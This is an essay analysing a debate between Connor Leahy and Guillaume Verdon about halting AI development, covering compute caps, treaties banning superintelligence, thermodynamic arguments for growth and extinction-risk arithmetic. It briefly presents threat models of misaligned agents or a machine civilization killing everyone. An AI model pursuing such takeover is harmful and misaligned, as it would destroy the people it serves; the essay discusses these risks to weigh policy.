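
Leahy signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. In their post that year, he and Gabe wrote that there was "more than a 10% chance we all die" unless progress towards AGI stopped. They did not explain how they arrived at the figure. If it is right, the expected toll is over 800 million deaths, so the case for stopping does not depend on catastrophe being likely.

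Leahy also favoured limits on the computing power that developers may use to train AI. The most specific early proposal came from his colleagues Miotti and Wasil (2023), who recommended in *Taking control* a worldwide ban on training any system with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Andrea Miotti worked at both Conjecture and ControlAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk from AI. Developers below the cap but above a lower threshold would have to show that their systems were safe. An international consortium would enforce the cap and study how to control more powerful AI. Their draft of *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap* also starts the ban at 10^24 operations and sets a "danger threshold" at 10^21.

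A good AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would do 10^21 operations in about a month, and a thousand chips would do 10^24. A government could probably find most clusters of a thousand chips, especially as so few companies make the chips, but it would have much more trouble finding a single chip.

The larger difficulty is that engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, after ten years a developer who stays under the cap can build what would once have required a thousand times as much. The problem is worse if Leahy's own claims are right. He told Hotz that somebody might discover an algorithm so efficient that a mobile phone could run a human-level AI, and that more than a hundred organizations already had enough computing power to "break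 the world" with the right software. A cap would therefore delay dangerous AI, but nobody could say for how long.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to address this in a November 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, check their use, and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. The institute concedes that new methods could still weaken the limits and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt them.

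Leahy's campaigning has since focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *The Compendium*, which he published with Alfour and colleagues in 2024, collects the arguments about the race to build AGI and how to avoid catastrophe. They promised to keep revising it. In March 2026 Leahy announced that he was leaving Conjecture to become US director of ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. The group says it has briefed more than a hundred members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. It does not support moratoriums on building AI data centres, because they would not stop superintelligence from being built elsewhere.

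A universal ban also partly answers Hotz's worry about concentrated power. Leahy's 2023 plan would have left a well-guarded laboratory in charge of a powerful machine that obeyed any order, good or bad, and his colleagues' consortium might have had similar power. Under a ban, nobody is supposed to have such a machine. In Ashby's summary, Leahy calls superintelligence an adversary rather than a weapon, and says it would destroy whichever nation built it. If governments believed this, they would have a selfish reason to comply. They would still have to give inspectors considerable power. On the day of the Verdon debate, Leahy discussed institutions that would be dynamic, competent and incorruptible, but such institutions are rare.

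### Acting before the danger is certain

Greenberg asked why this prediction of the end of the world should be different from the many before it. Leahy said that past prophets' records were not evidence about AI. He gave the example of a turkey, which has good evidence that the farmer is its friend until Thanksgiving. He expected each two-year period to bring at least as much progress as the one before, and thought that sceptics should explain why progress would stop.

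Greenberg then suggested that smaller disasters might come first and prompt governments to act. Leahy thought it immoral to hope for deaths, and doubted that people would recognize such disasters as a warning, since they had repeatedly changed their minds about what would count as real AI. He also said that people can react to exponential growth only too early or too late.

His forecast of rapid progress has held up well. But he also told Greenberg that once someone switched on a sufficiently powerful agent without strong guarantees of alignment, everyone would be dead within a few years at most. Agents far more capable than AutoGPT are now in everyday use without such guarantees, and they have not caused a catastrophe of that kind. This is some evidence against the more alarming versions of his view, but it is limited because he never said how powerful such an agent would have to be.

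Not knowing when AI will become dangerous does not by itself defeat the case for restraint, because a ban that comes too late is useless. Leahy told Hotz that when all of humanity may be at stake, the sensible default is to take a few more years to understand the danger. The losses from waiting include whatever AI would have achieved in the meantime, such as new medicines, and they grow with every year that alignment remains unsolved.

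## Whether physics can say what to value

About fifty minutes into the recording, Verdon asked Leahy how his values could be anything other than growth. Leahy answered that he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why Leahy liked friendship, then answered that evolution had built it into people. Leahy said Verdon was confusing what is with what ought to be. This account comes from the notes of a listener who warned that the conversation was chaotic.

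Verdon and Leahy spent nearly forty minutes, in two stretches, on growth, values and morality, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter list. Listeners disagreed about whether Verdon had made a mistake. The note-taker thought he had not, and that Leahy had used a fashionable phrase to dismiss him. Others thought the mistake was obvious, though one of them, who shared Leahy's fears about AI, complained that Leahy never explained it to the audience.

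### Where values come from

Hume argued that facts alone never yield a conclusion about what to do. The fact that a mushroom is poisonous gives someone a reason not to eat it only when combined with the judgment that they should stay alive. That judgment is usually so obvious that people leave it out.

Verdon's remark about evolution is a factual claim and probably true, but it does not by itself support the conclusion he wanted to draw. He had just asked how Leahy's values could differ from growth, so he presumably meant that friendship exists because it helped our ancestors survive and multiply, and that anyone who values friendship therefore values growth without knowing it. That conclusion also requires the premise that what a person really wants is whatever caused the desire to evolve. Few people believe this in other cases. For example, humans enjoy sex because it led their ancestors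 to have children, but a couple using contraception are not mistaken about what they want.

The argument would also count against Verdon. Ambition and curiosity presumably evolved too, so if an evolutionary origin shows that friendship is not a real value, it also shows that his enthusiasm for larger civilizations does not reflect one.

A writer on the e/acc side made a more careful attempt in a Twitter thread. The writer began by equating what ought to be with what is probable, and admitted to misusing the terms on purpose. The thread then argued seriously that people get their values from their culture, that cultures compete, and that the values that last are those that help their holders grow in number and power. The writer concluded that what people approve of and what thermodynamics makes likely should converge over time.

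Perhaps they will, but this is a forecast of what people will approve of, and a person can expect a value to prevail and still oppose it. Many cultures grew by conquering and enslaving their neighbours, and their success did not make conquest right.

The thread does contain a sound practical point: a society that neglects growth may be unable to protect anything else it cares about. Leahy could have granted this without giving up his position, since he wants his friends to be alive in fifty years and they will need food, medicine and defence. But growth would then be an instrumental goal, something people want only as a means. Verdon seemed to treat it as a terminal goal, something to want for its own sake.

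In this exchange, neither man conceded the point that the other needed. Verdon needed Leahy to accept that values are subject to selection, so that no group can long keep values that hinder its growth. Leahy needed Verdon to accept that growth could be bad in at least one case, so that they could discuss which cases. Leahy repeatedly asked what Verdon's values were, but Verdon explained where values come from instead.

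Verdon and Leahy probably agreed about the science more than they seemed to. Speaking to Machine Learning Street Talk on the day of the debate, Leahy described life as a process that "rides entropy". When he separated the parts of morality, he cited "Hume's guillotine", another name for the is–ought gap. He could accept much of Verdon's account of how life arose and still deny that it settled what life was for.

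Verdon gave his own explanation for such deadlocks in a live audio session on 4 February, the day after the debate came out, which AlphaGrowth transcribed. He compared rationalists, the online community from which many of AI's critics come, to mathematicians who would rather reason flawlessly from bad assumptions than roughly from good ones. He said his own assumptions rested on physics and that he could not convey them to people who had not learned it. Verdon may therefore have thought he was presenting evidence where Leahy saw a missing step in the argument.

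### What the Crooks theorem supports

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord wrote that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", meaning a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilizations. They traced this bias to the Crooks theorem, which compares the odds of a process with the odds of its reverse. Crooks derived the theorem for systems driven by an outside force in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation for free energy*.

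Physicists value the theorem for reasons that have little to do with civilizations. *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007), a review, presents it as an account of how irreversible behaviour arises from laws of motion that work equally well forwards and backwards in time. The theorem is also useful in the laboratory. Pulling a molecule apart quickly wastes a different amount of work each time, but an experimenter who averages the results in the right way can recover the free energy difference between the molecule's folded and unfolded states. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) describes this link between a process out of equilibrium and a property of systems in equilibrium as what makes the closely related Jarzynski relation so interesting.

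Ranking possible futures requires using the theorem twice. Suppose a system starts in state A and may end in either B or C. Dividing the theorem for one journey by the theorem for the other gives:

P(A→B) / P(A→C) = [P(B→A) / P(C→A)] × e^((σB − σC)/k)

The left side is how much more likely B is than C, which is what Verdon wants to know. On the right, σB and σC are the entropy produced on the way to B and to C, and k is Boltzmann's constant. P(B→A) and P(C→A) are the probabilities of returning to A from B and from C when the outside push runs in reverse. The formula holds for exactly specified starting and finishing states, and broader outcomes require averages.

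Suppose the journey to B produces ten more units of entropy than the journey to C. The last term is then about 22,000. The formula still allows the system to reach B and C equally often, provided that the return from B is 22,000 times rarer than the return from C. In that case, the extra dissipation makes the journey to B harder to undo without making B any easier to reach. Predicting the outcome therefore also requires knowing the chances of return, which depend on the details of the system.

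*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that rejects e/acc but finds no error in England's derivation, explains the four terms in his equation for broader outcomes. A system is more likely to end in a state if the state is close to thermal equilibrium, if the system can reach it without a long and complicated series of steps, and if the paths to it dissipate a lot of energy on average and do so consistently. Dissipation therefore makes a state more likely, but living things are far from equilibrium and hard to assemble, which both make a state less likely.

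Specialists differ over how strong the effect of dissipation is. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), England and his colleagues presented dissipative adaptation as a general tendency of systems driven by an outside force. They stressed that the argument did not depend on self-copying or natural selection, so it would cover matter that was never alive. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review, interpreted this favourably, as meaning that systems are more likely to follow paths with higher dissipation. But the review also gives England's formula for things that copy themselves, in which dissipation sets a maximum speed of growth, and a high maximum allows fast growth without causing it.

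*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) was more sceptical. It described a simulation of toy chemistry by Kachman, Owen and England himself. The simulated matter absorbed a lot of energy early on, which allowed it to change irreversibly, but it ended up in states that absorbed less. The result is consistent with Crooks's theorem but counts against the idea that matter always adapts to capture more energy.

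Verdon's bolder statements resemble a separate hypothesis, the principle of maximum entropy production, under which systems with a steady supply of energy settle into whatever state produces entropy fastest. The physicist Garth Paltridge had some success with this idea when he calculated which pattern of temperatures would maximize entropy production in the Earth's atmosphere and got roughly the actual pattern. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) cites his work and is sympathetic to the principle, but calls it hypothetical and says precise experiments are lacking. It adds that any such principle must specify whether it concerns the entropy produced inside the organized system, in its energy source, or in both.

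No one has securely derived the principle from the fluctuation theorem either. *Comment on an information theoretic approach to the study of non-equilibrium steady* (2010) reported a fundamental problem in the best-known attempt to derive both the principle and the theorem from information theory, and cited another paper's claim that the correct assumption would predict minimum entropy production. *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions of complex Ginzburg-Landau* (2014) offered a counterexample to the principle.

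A further difficulty is that England's equation applies to systems driven from outside, and nobody knows of anything outside the universe that drives it. The Earth qualifies because the sun drives it, but sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on a forest or on bare rock. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares the Earth with Mercury, which is much smaller but so much closer to the sun that it receives about the same total amount of sunlight. Mercury has no life, and it dissipates all of that sunlight.

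Even if physics favoured growing civilizations, that would not make growth a duty. As the same essay notes, infant death was common for most of human history, and people did not accept it just because it was natural.

E/acc's supporters seem to have quite openly treated a physical tendency as a purpose. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* had listened to Verdon and others on Twitter. He reported that they argued, apparently in earnest, that the universe exists to increase entropy as fast as possible and that humans should adopt this purpose. He was hostile to their view and may have oversimplified it.

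One reader of Verdon's newsletter responded with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Another reader replied to a similar objection that supporters of e/acc need not accept whatever happens naturally. They believe life is worth expanding, this reader said, so they consider anything that would wipe humans out bad. This view is coherent, and many people would share it, but it starts from the judgment that life is good. Thermodynamics may help people work out how to expand life, as it helps engineers build power stations, but it does not help show that life is worth expanding.

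### Should e/acc want the vacuum to collapse?

When the two men returned to morality about an hour and a half into the debate, Leahy questioned e/acc's goal. According to the note-taker, he said that e/acc was not about maximizing entropy, and Verdon agreed, saying it was about maximizing free energy. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum. They had discussed this an hour earlier as an invention that somebody might have to hide or ban.

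If the space around us is a false vacuum, its collapse would spread as a bubble at almost the speed of light and release far more energy than any civilization could. Someone whose only aim was to release energy would have to consider this the best possible outcome.

Whether Verdon was committed to that depends on what he meant by maximizing free energy, and his writings allow several meanings.

| Quantity to maximize | Would collapse increase it? | What else would increase it |
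| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy, or the speed of producing it | Probably | Dropping matter into black holes |
| The stock of free energy | No, collapse would use up the stock | Leaving fuel unburned |
| The free energy that a civilization captures and uses | No, no civilization would be left | Wasteful consumption |
| Intelligence or conscious life | No | More minds, human or not |

Taken literally, Verdon's answer in the debate refers to the stock of free energy. That would be an odd goal for an accelerationist, since a civilization grows by spending free energy, and the surest way to preserve it is to do nothing. A commenter on the listener's notes thought Verdon had spoken loosely and meant the rate at which free energy is dissipated. The 2022 newsletter supports this reading where it praises turning free energy into entropy faster. Elsewhere, though, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*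 describes civilizations finding free energy and "converting it to utility". Utility means usefulness to somebody, so dissipating energy by collapsing the vacuum would not count.

If the goal were to maximize entropy, the Earth would contribute most by falling into a black hole. This objection doesn't depend on an exotic theory of the vacuum. A black hole's entropy rises with the square of its mass. According to a calculation in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, dropping a quantity of nutrients into any realistic black hole left by a star would produce more entropy than feeding them to bacteria, however many generations the bacteria went through. The giant black holes at the centres of galaxies already hold more than 10^23 times as much entropy as all the stars in the observable universe.

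The note-taker called Leahy's question bad faith, because Verdon obviously did not want to destroy the universe. The commenter who suspected Verdon of speaking loosely agreed that Leahy had debated badly, but defended this question. Listeners normally assume that someone who says he values a thing allows for sensible exceptions. But Verdon had cited the Crooks theorem as his authority. Its exponent contains the entropy produced and no term for human interests, so Leahy was entitled to take him literally.

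That is a fair reply to anyone who claims to derive a goal from an equation, but it wrongly treats the theorem as a strict rule about value. The exponent contains no exception for human interests because it has nothing to do with interests, and the same would be true if people wanted as little entropy as possible. So the false-vacuum question is an objection to Verdon's position only to the extent that he derived his goal from the theorem. If he merely found the physics encouraging, he could simply have answered that a collapse would leave nobody to use the energy.

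Another commenter came close to giving that answer for him by asking how anybody would harness the energy of a collapsing vacuum, since free energy is energy available for work. The physicist Sidney Coleman calculated in 1977 that nearly all of the energy would go into the wall of the expanding bubble. The wall would travel so fast that people would have almost no warning and no time to build a way to capture the energy. The energy might not count as dissipated until the wall struck something.

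This answers Leahy's vacuum example, but only by adding a civilization that captures energy for its own purposes, and physics does not show why that civilization should continue or who should belong to it. Leahy could have asked a better question by replacing the vacuum with a civilization of machines that captures a galaxy's energy after killing everyone. That outcome would score very high on energy captured and used, and it is much closer to what he fears.

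### Pushing a goal to its limit

The note-taker also objected more broadly to Leahy's method. Leahy would get Verdon to state a goal, push it to its extreme, and show that the result was monstrous. The note-taker argued that any goal fails this test. By the same reasoning, someone who likes puppies and friendship must want everyone to starve, because people busy cuddling will grow no food, and someone who wants to stop AI must welcome human extinction, because that would stop it.

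Leahy's defenders appealed to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A mild form of the law follows from arithmetic. If a score is the sum of skill and luck, and the two are independent and vary in the same way, then on average half of the top scorer's lead is luck. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, but he is probably less skilled than his score suggests.

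The severe form appears when people pursue a measure so hard that it stops indicating what it once did. Energy use is a good sign of welfare in poor countries, where more of it means lighting, clean water and hospitals. The connection is much weaker among rich countries. The average American uses about twice as much energy as the average Japanese person and dies about five years younger. A reader of *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* said that judging a civilization by the energy it spends was like judging programmers by the number of lines they write.

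In *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?*, another online discussion, a commenter accused the movement's supporters of adopting a proxy, forgetting that it is a proxy, pursuing it until it conflicts with what they first wanted, and then siding with the proxy. The commenter suspected that a committed accelerationist would instead say that the universe's original goal was entropy and that humans went astray when they began to value love, friendship and staying alive. That answer works only if the universe has goals, which nothing in the work of Crooks or England suggests.

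The parodies of Leahy's own position are weaker than they look. Leahy wants to stop AI so that people will go on living, so extinction would defeat the purpose. He also wants more than friendship. A person who wants dinner and a night's sleep as well will eventually set the puppy down, because each want limits the others. Pushing a goal to the limit does damage when it is someone's only terminal goal. Verdon knew this was true of happiness, since his picture of people wired to pleasure machines made the same kind of argument, so he could not consistently object to Leahy's.

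The note-taker made a stronger argument in reply to one of Leahy's defenders, who had said that extremes were the whole point because a superintelligent AI without human values would push its goals to the limit. The note-taker answered that, in that case, Leahy should have argued for this claim about AI. Showing that Verdon's philosophy fails at the extremes does not establish that any machine will go to them. The note-taker was right, and the omission weakened Leahy's case, because a listener who did not already share his view of AI would have had little idea why he kept returning to cosmic disasters.

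The extremes of growth matter more for Verdon's goal than for most people's. A politician who promises growth means a few per cent before the next election, which is too little to raise questions about the extremes. Verdon looks forward to civilizations that use the power of whole stars and galaxies, and he expects competition to select for growth all the way to that scale. If growth ever stops improving human welfare, it will presumably happen during that expansion.

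Readers of *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* also argued over whether growth could be valuable in itself. One imagined people who bake huge amounts of bread that nobody wants and throw it away, or who sit in a circle taking apart and rebuilding one another's paperclips. He thought their activity would be worthless because all worth ultimately comes from somebody's enjoyment. Another reader objected that Leonardo da Vinci would have refused a harmless drug that made him happier but stopped him working, so his work was not merely a means to pleasure, even his own.

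The Leonardo example is perhaps the best defence of Verdon's outlook, and it does not involve thermodynamics. Plenty of people think that building and discovering things is part of a good life, not just a means to one, and that a civilization that stopped would have lost something even if everyone in it was content. But they admire Leonardo for his paintings and notebooks, not for how much energy he used.

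### Verdon's concession

Mowshowitz records in a footnote that Verdon briefly but clearly admitted during the debate that free energy and growth were not his only terminal values, which gave Leahy at least part of what he needed. The footnote does not quote Verdon or list his other values. Consciousness was probably one of them. A reader of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Mowshowitz's earlier article, recalled Verdon saying that murderous AI was unlikely because a world with less consciousness would have lower value than one with more. This prediction makes another leap between is and ought, this time from ought to is, since bad things can still happen. The remark is nevertheless the clearest statement on record from around that time of what Verdon cares about.

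If Verdon values consciousness for its own sake, he has an ordinary reason to dread the collapse of the vacuum, and he can want a larger civilization without appealing to physics to justify it. But he loses the objectivity he claimed for energy, because he must weigh it against something nobody knows how to measure. He also has to say how much growth he would give up when growth and consciousness conflict. Leahy had sought that kind of answer since the opening minutes, when he asked whether Verdon would ban any technology.

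## Which technologies to ban, and when to stop

Leahy opened the debate by asking whether people should ever ban a technology. The listener who took notes on the friendship exchange wrote that Verdon avoided answering for a long time, then conceded that a ban could possibly be right for some technologies. An hour into the debate, the listener thought this was the only concrete thing either man had said.

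Estimates of how long Verdon took to answer the ban question vary. Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter on the question lasts about sixteen minutes. One listener guessed that Verdon took ten minutes to respond at all, and Leahy complained afterwards about people who need twenty minutes to give a simple yes or no.

Leahy explained online that he asks such questions to find out whether an opponent would accept some policy if a certain claim were true, before arguing about whether it is true. Three hours of evidence about AI would be wasted on someone who would reject every ban, however terrible the technology, while someone who accepts that a dangerous enough technology deserves a ban has a reason to discuss how dangerous AI is. On this view, Verdon's delay was evasion, because he could easily have answered yes without committing himself to anything about AI.

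But Verdon may have expected that if he accepted a ban in an extreme hypothetical case, Leahy would simply declare that AI was such a case. He also fears the people who would enforce a ban more than he fears most inventions. In the 4 February audio session that AlphaGrowth transcribed, he said that people who want a central body to impose order never explain who would keep that body in check.

That would justify a careful answer, but hardly ten minutes of not answering. Verdon could have said that some bans are right but that he trusts almost nobody to choose them. He said something close to this in the audio session, where he accepted some top-down control as long as it was very light.

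### From leaded gasoline to hostile aliens

The next eight minutes of the debate were about leaded gasoline, which nearly everyone now agrees governments were right to ban. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Ethanol also worked, but nobody could patent it. Leaded fuel went on sale in 1923. The following year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the additive, some of them delirious. Sales stopped for a time, then resumed after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. For decades, the industry's leading scientist argued that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product.

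The United States began to reduce the lead in gasoline in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. American children's average blood lead has fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s, largely because of these measures. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

Leaded gasoline is a difficult case for Verdon's claim that customers will keep AI safe, because it had satisfied customers for fifty years. Drivers got smoother engines while other people's children breathed the lead, so demand gave sellers no reason to stop. Another speaker in the audio session made a similar point about carbon emissions. He argued that making polluters pay for the harm they impose on everybody is compatible with a free market and doesn't require the government to regulate everything else. A supporter of e/acc could accept this and still oppose most controls on AI.

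The same history also supports Verdon's side in one respect. Lead did enormous damage, but slowly, and people survived to measure it, argue about it and change the law. Countries could act one at a time, and a country that banned lead early benefited even if its neighbours still allowed it.

None of this would be true of Leahy's next example, a method for collapsing the false vacuum. A single use would destroy everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake, so a ban that 99% of laboratories obeyed would offer very little protection. Here the example raised practical questions, such as whether the discoverer should keep the method secret. Leahy later used it to test e/acc's goal.

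Physicists faced a real version of this question when some people feared that particle colliders might trigger a collapse of the vacuum. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with one another and with ordinary matter for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could destroy the vacuum, they would have done so already. The mere possibility of a catastrophe was therefore a reason to check the risk but not a sufficient reason to stop. No comparable natural record exists for machines more intelligent than people.

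Verdon replied by asking what if there are dangerous aliens. The exchange lasted only two minutes. He presumably meant that refusing powerful technology also carries risks, because a civilization that stays weak cannot defend itself against an enemy or a disaster that it did not cause. This was a fair answer to the example of a device that destroys the universe. Both cases are speculative, and someone who counts remote dangers from building things should also count those from not building them.

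Stopping technological progress carries a real risk even without aliens. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit by about half an hour, which no earlier civilization could have done. But natural dangers are probably small. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reasoned that humans would be unlikely to have lasted some 200,000 years if nature often wiped out species like ours. They put the yearly risk of natural extinction almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, or about 0.7% a century. That limit also covers hostile aliens who arrive without provocation. Leahy and his co-author Gabe had put the risk from AI at more than 10%, so if they are anywhere near right, natural dangers are not much of a reason to hurry.

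Dangers that people have already created are a better argument for Verdon's position. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would remain even if AI research stopped tomorrow, and more capable AI might help with both or make both worse.

### Rolling the dice

About two hours and forty minutes into the debate, Leahy gave the general argument behind his examples. He said that people who keep rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, will eventually roll extinction, though he did not claim to know which technology would go wrong or when.

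A commenter who replied to the listener's notes quoted other passages from a machine transcript to show that Leahy had been arguing this all along. In them, Leahy said his main concern was technology in general, and that if he had been born fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons instead. He said a civilization that accelerated without trying to be careful might last a hundred years or a thousand, but would eventually have a fatal accident. He recalled two occasions in the Cold War when one person had prevented a nuclear launch. He was presumably thinking of Vasili Arkhipov, who in 1962 refused to approve the firing of a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine, and Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false.

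Leahy also said that the world is not "ergodic". In an ergodic process, what happens to one participant over a long time matches the average over many participants. Russian roulette is not ergodic. If six people each play once with a six-chambered revolver for a million dollars, on average five survive and become rich. One person who plays six times has a 33% chance of surviving.

This matters for a movement that values growth. Suppose every new technology has a 99% chance of doubling the size of civilization and a 1% chance of ending it. After a hundred such technologies, the average size, counting extinction as zero, is about 5 × 10^29 times the starting size. Anyone who wanted only to maximize that average would keep developing new technologies forever. But there is a 63% chance that nobody is left after the first hundred, and all of the gain comes from the other 37% of cases.

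The 37% comes from multiplying 0.99 by itself a hundred times. If the risk changes from roll to roll, the chance of surviving n rolls is:

S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the risk on the first roll, p₂ the risk on the second, and so on. The result depends heavily on how the risk changes.

| Risk on each roll | Survival after 10 rolls | Survival after 100 rolls | Survival in the long run |
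| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 37% | None |
| Starts at 1% and rises by a tenth each time | 85% | None | None |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each time | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% divided by the number of the roll | 97% | 95% | None, but extremely slowly |

In the third row, the risks (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on) never add up to more than 10%, so a civilization that reduces its risk this fast has about a 90% chance of surviving forever. Such survival is possible only if the total of all the risks is finite. In the last row the total grows without limit, so extinction is mathematically certain, but the chance of survival does not fall to half until about 10^30 rolls. Leahy's "eventually" can therefore mean anything from a few decades to longer than the stars will shine.

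So the argument is valid for the civilization Leahy described, which never removes a bad face, but it doesn't show that ours is like that. People do remove some bad faces. Aircraft, for example, have become far safer as flying has spread, because investigators study every crash. Leahy would reply that this method works only for accidents that leave someone alive to investigate, and that more powerful technology makes accidents larger. If he is right about both, the second row, where the risk reaches 100% on the fiftieth roll, is closer to the truth.

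The calculation also leaves out the risks that remain if people stop gambling. Suppose, for illustration, that existing weapons and diseases carry a 0.2% risk of extinction each year, and that one gamble on advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of permanently removing all extinction risk. If people never take the gamble, their chance of surviving stays above 90% for about 53 years and then falls below it.

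The gamble can also be taken later, so this does not necessarily favour acceleration. If ten years of research would halve its risk from 10% to 5%, waiting gives a 93% chance of survival, after accounting for a 2% risk of dying in the meantime. If the research achieves nothing, waiting lowers the chance from 90% to 88%. Delay is therefore worthwhile when it reduces the gamble's risk faster than other dangers accumulate. To justify a pause, someone as worried as Leahy has to show that it would produce real progress on alignment, while someone as hopeful as Verdon has to show that it would not or that the gamble is already safe.

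### Bostrom's urn

The commenter equated Leahy's argument with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck, since nobody has been checking the colour before drawing. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

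In his main example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. Real nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which take a large industrial effort to produce. Nobody could have known this before the 1930s. If a person could have released the same energy with sand and a microwave oven, cities would probably not have lasted long, because among millions of people a few will always want to destroy a city.

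Other black balls would be dangerous even if nobody wanted to commit mass murder. A weapon might give each of two rival states a strong reason to strike first, or millions of people might each do a little harm that adds up, as in climate change but far worse. An experiment might also have an effect that nobody expected. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because the bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the explosion.

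Bostrom's claim is more careful than Leahy's in two ways. He counts a technology as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or does comparable economic damage, so a black ball need not mean extinction. He also says that such devastation would be very likely only while the world remains in a "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing harm, nobody can reliably settle conflicts between states, and people have a wide variety of motives. He proposes developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and discusses much stronger policing and global government. Verdon would regard global government as a black ball itself, and Bostrom acknowledges that stronger policing and global government could produce tyranny.

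Another commenter on the notes defined a black ball by the imbalance between attack and defence. A machine gun does not qualify, because a large government can have a hundred guns for every one that a private person buys. A virus that spread silently and killed after a long delay might qualify, since making genetic material is cheap and hospital care is not. The same commenter thought Verdon could make his case without thermodynamics, by arguing that technology has done more good than harm since the Industrial Revolution and has produced no black ball, so people should carry on unless somebody shows that one exists. The commenter added the fair objection that much of this benefit depended on governments, which, for instance, stopped mine owners from growing rich while miners lost their limbs.

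The good record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose people have made 300 inventions powerful enough to count as draws, and all were safe. If each had carried a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of such a record would be about 5%. The record therefore makes a risk much above 1% implausible, but does little to rule out a 0.5% risk. Survivorship also weakens the evidence, since people can look back on their civilization's record only if it has survived. The record is least informative about inventions unlike any before them, and people on both sides of this debate expect AI to be one.

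The listener had a different and serious objection. Nobody in the debate favoured destroying the world. Verdon and Leahy disagreed about whether AI is a black ball, and neither the urn nor the dice analogy can settle that. The commenter answered that Leahy was talking about technology as a whole, with AI as the most urgent case. That is true of the passages in the transcript, but a general argument for caution doesn't establish which technologies require it. To justify a halt in AI research, Leahy also needed the argument about alignment that he had given Spencer Greenberg eight months earlier.

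### When is the right time?

The listener also accused Leahy of attacking a position nobody held. Few people want to push technology forward forever, whatever happens, and the listener thought a pause in AI might one day be necessary. Verdon seemed to agree. When Leahy said people had to make policy and improve their institutions, Verdon replied that they should do all of it, but it was far too early.

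Leahy then asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. According to the listener, Verdon said little more than that it was not now. Leahy shouted that Verdon had no plan, and the conversation moved on to rocket flight paths and Neanderthals.

The listener took Verdon's side on the timing and compared worrying about deadly AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison the AI researcher Andrew Ng popularized in 2015. On this view, the world will have changed so much by the time Mars is crowded that plans made today will be useless. Similarly, the listener expected AI to improve gradually, leaving plenty of time to stop once people could see the danger and understand it better. The listener thought Leahy had simply assumed that progress would be too fast for this.

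The commenter replied that if astronomers found a comet with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years, nobody would suggest waiting until it was about to arrive. The commenter thought AI was probably decades or less from being that dangerous, and that the odds were much worse than 10%. Someone else adapted the Mars comparison, arguing that Mars can't currently support anyone, so even one visitor would overpopulate it, and that AI companies are in effect sending everyone there while promising to deal with the oxygen on arrival.

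The comet is the more useful comparison because it shows how Leahy's question could be answered. To make a comet miss, engineers must move it by roughly the radius of the Earth, 6,400 kilometres. If we ignore the details of its orbit, changing its speed by two centimetres a second is enough ten years before impact. With one month left, the change must be about 120 times as large. The right time to start is therefore the expected date of the danger, minus the time needed to prepare and a margin for error in both estimates.

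Leahy had given one of these numbers in his debate with George Hotz, where he said he thought a very capable group might solve alignment in about ten years. By that estimate, "too early" means that dangerous AI is more than ten years away. But Verdon had told Lex Fridman that forecasts in a chaotic system soon become worthless, and if he believes that, he cannot be confident that the danger is distant. Uncertainty about the date is a reason to leave a larger margin, but it does not follow that people should stop everything at once, since some preparations would be far less disruptive than a halt.

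In the audio session that weekend, Verdon did describe something like a plan. He mocked the demand to shut a machine down until people know it has no chance of doing harm, because he thought they would never know. He said nobody fully understands the human brain either, yet people found ways to live with one another. In his view, those who fear AI want an exact plan for controlling everything in advance, but the most anyone can have is a control loop that is fast and clever enough. A thermostat is a simple control loop. It measures the temperature, turns the heating on or off, and measures again, without needing a weather forecast.

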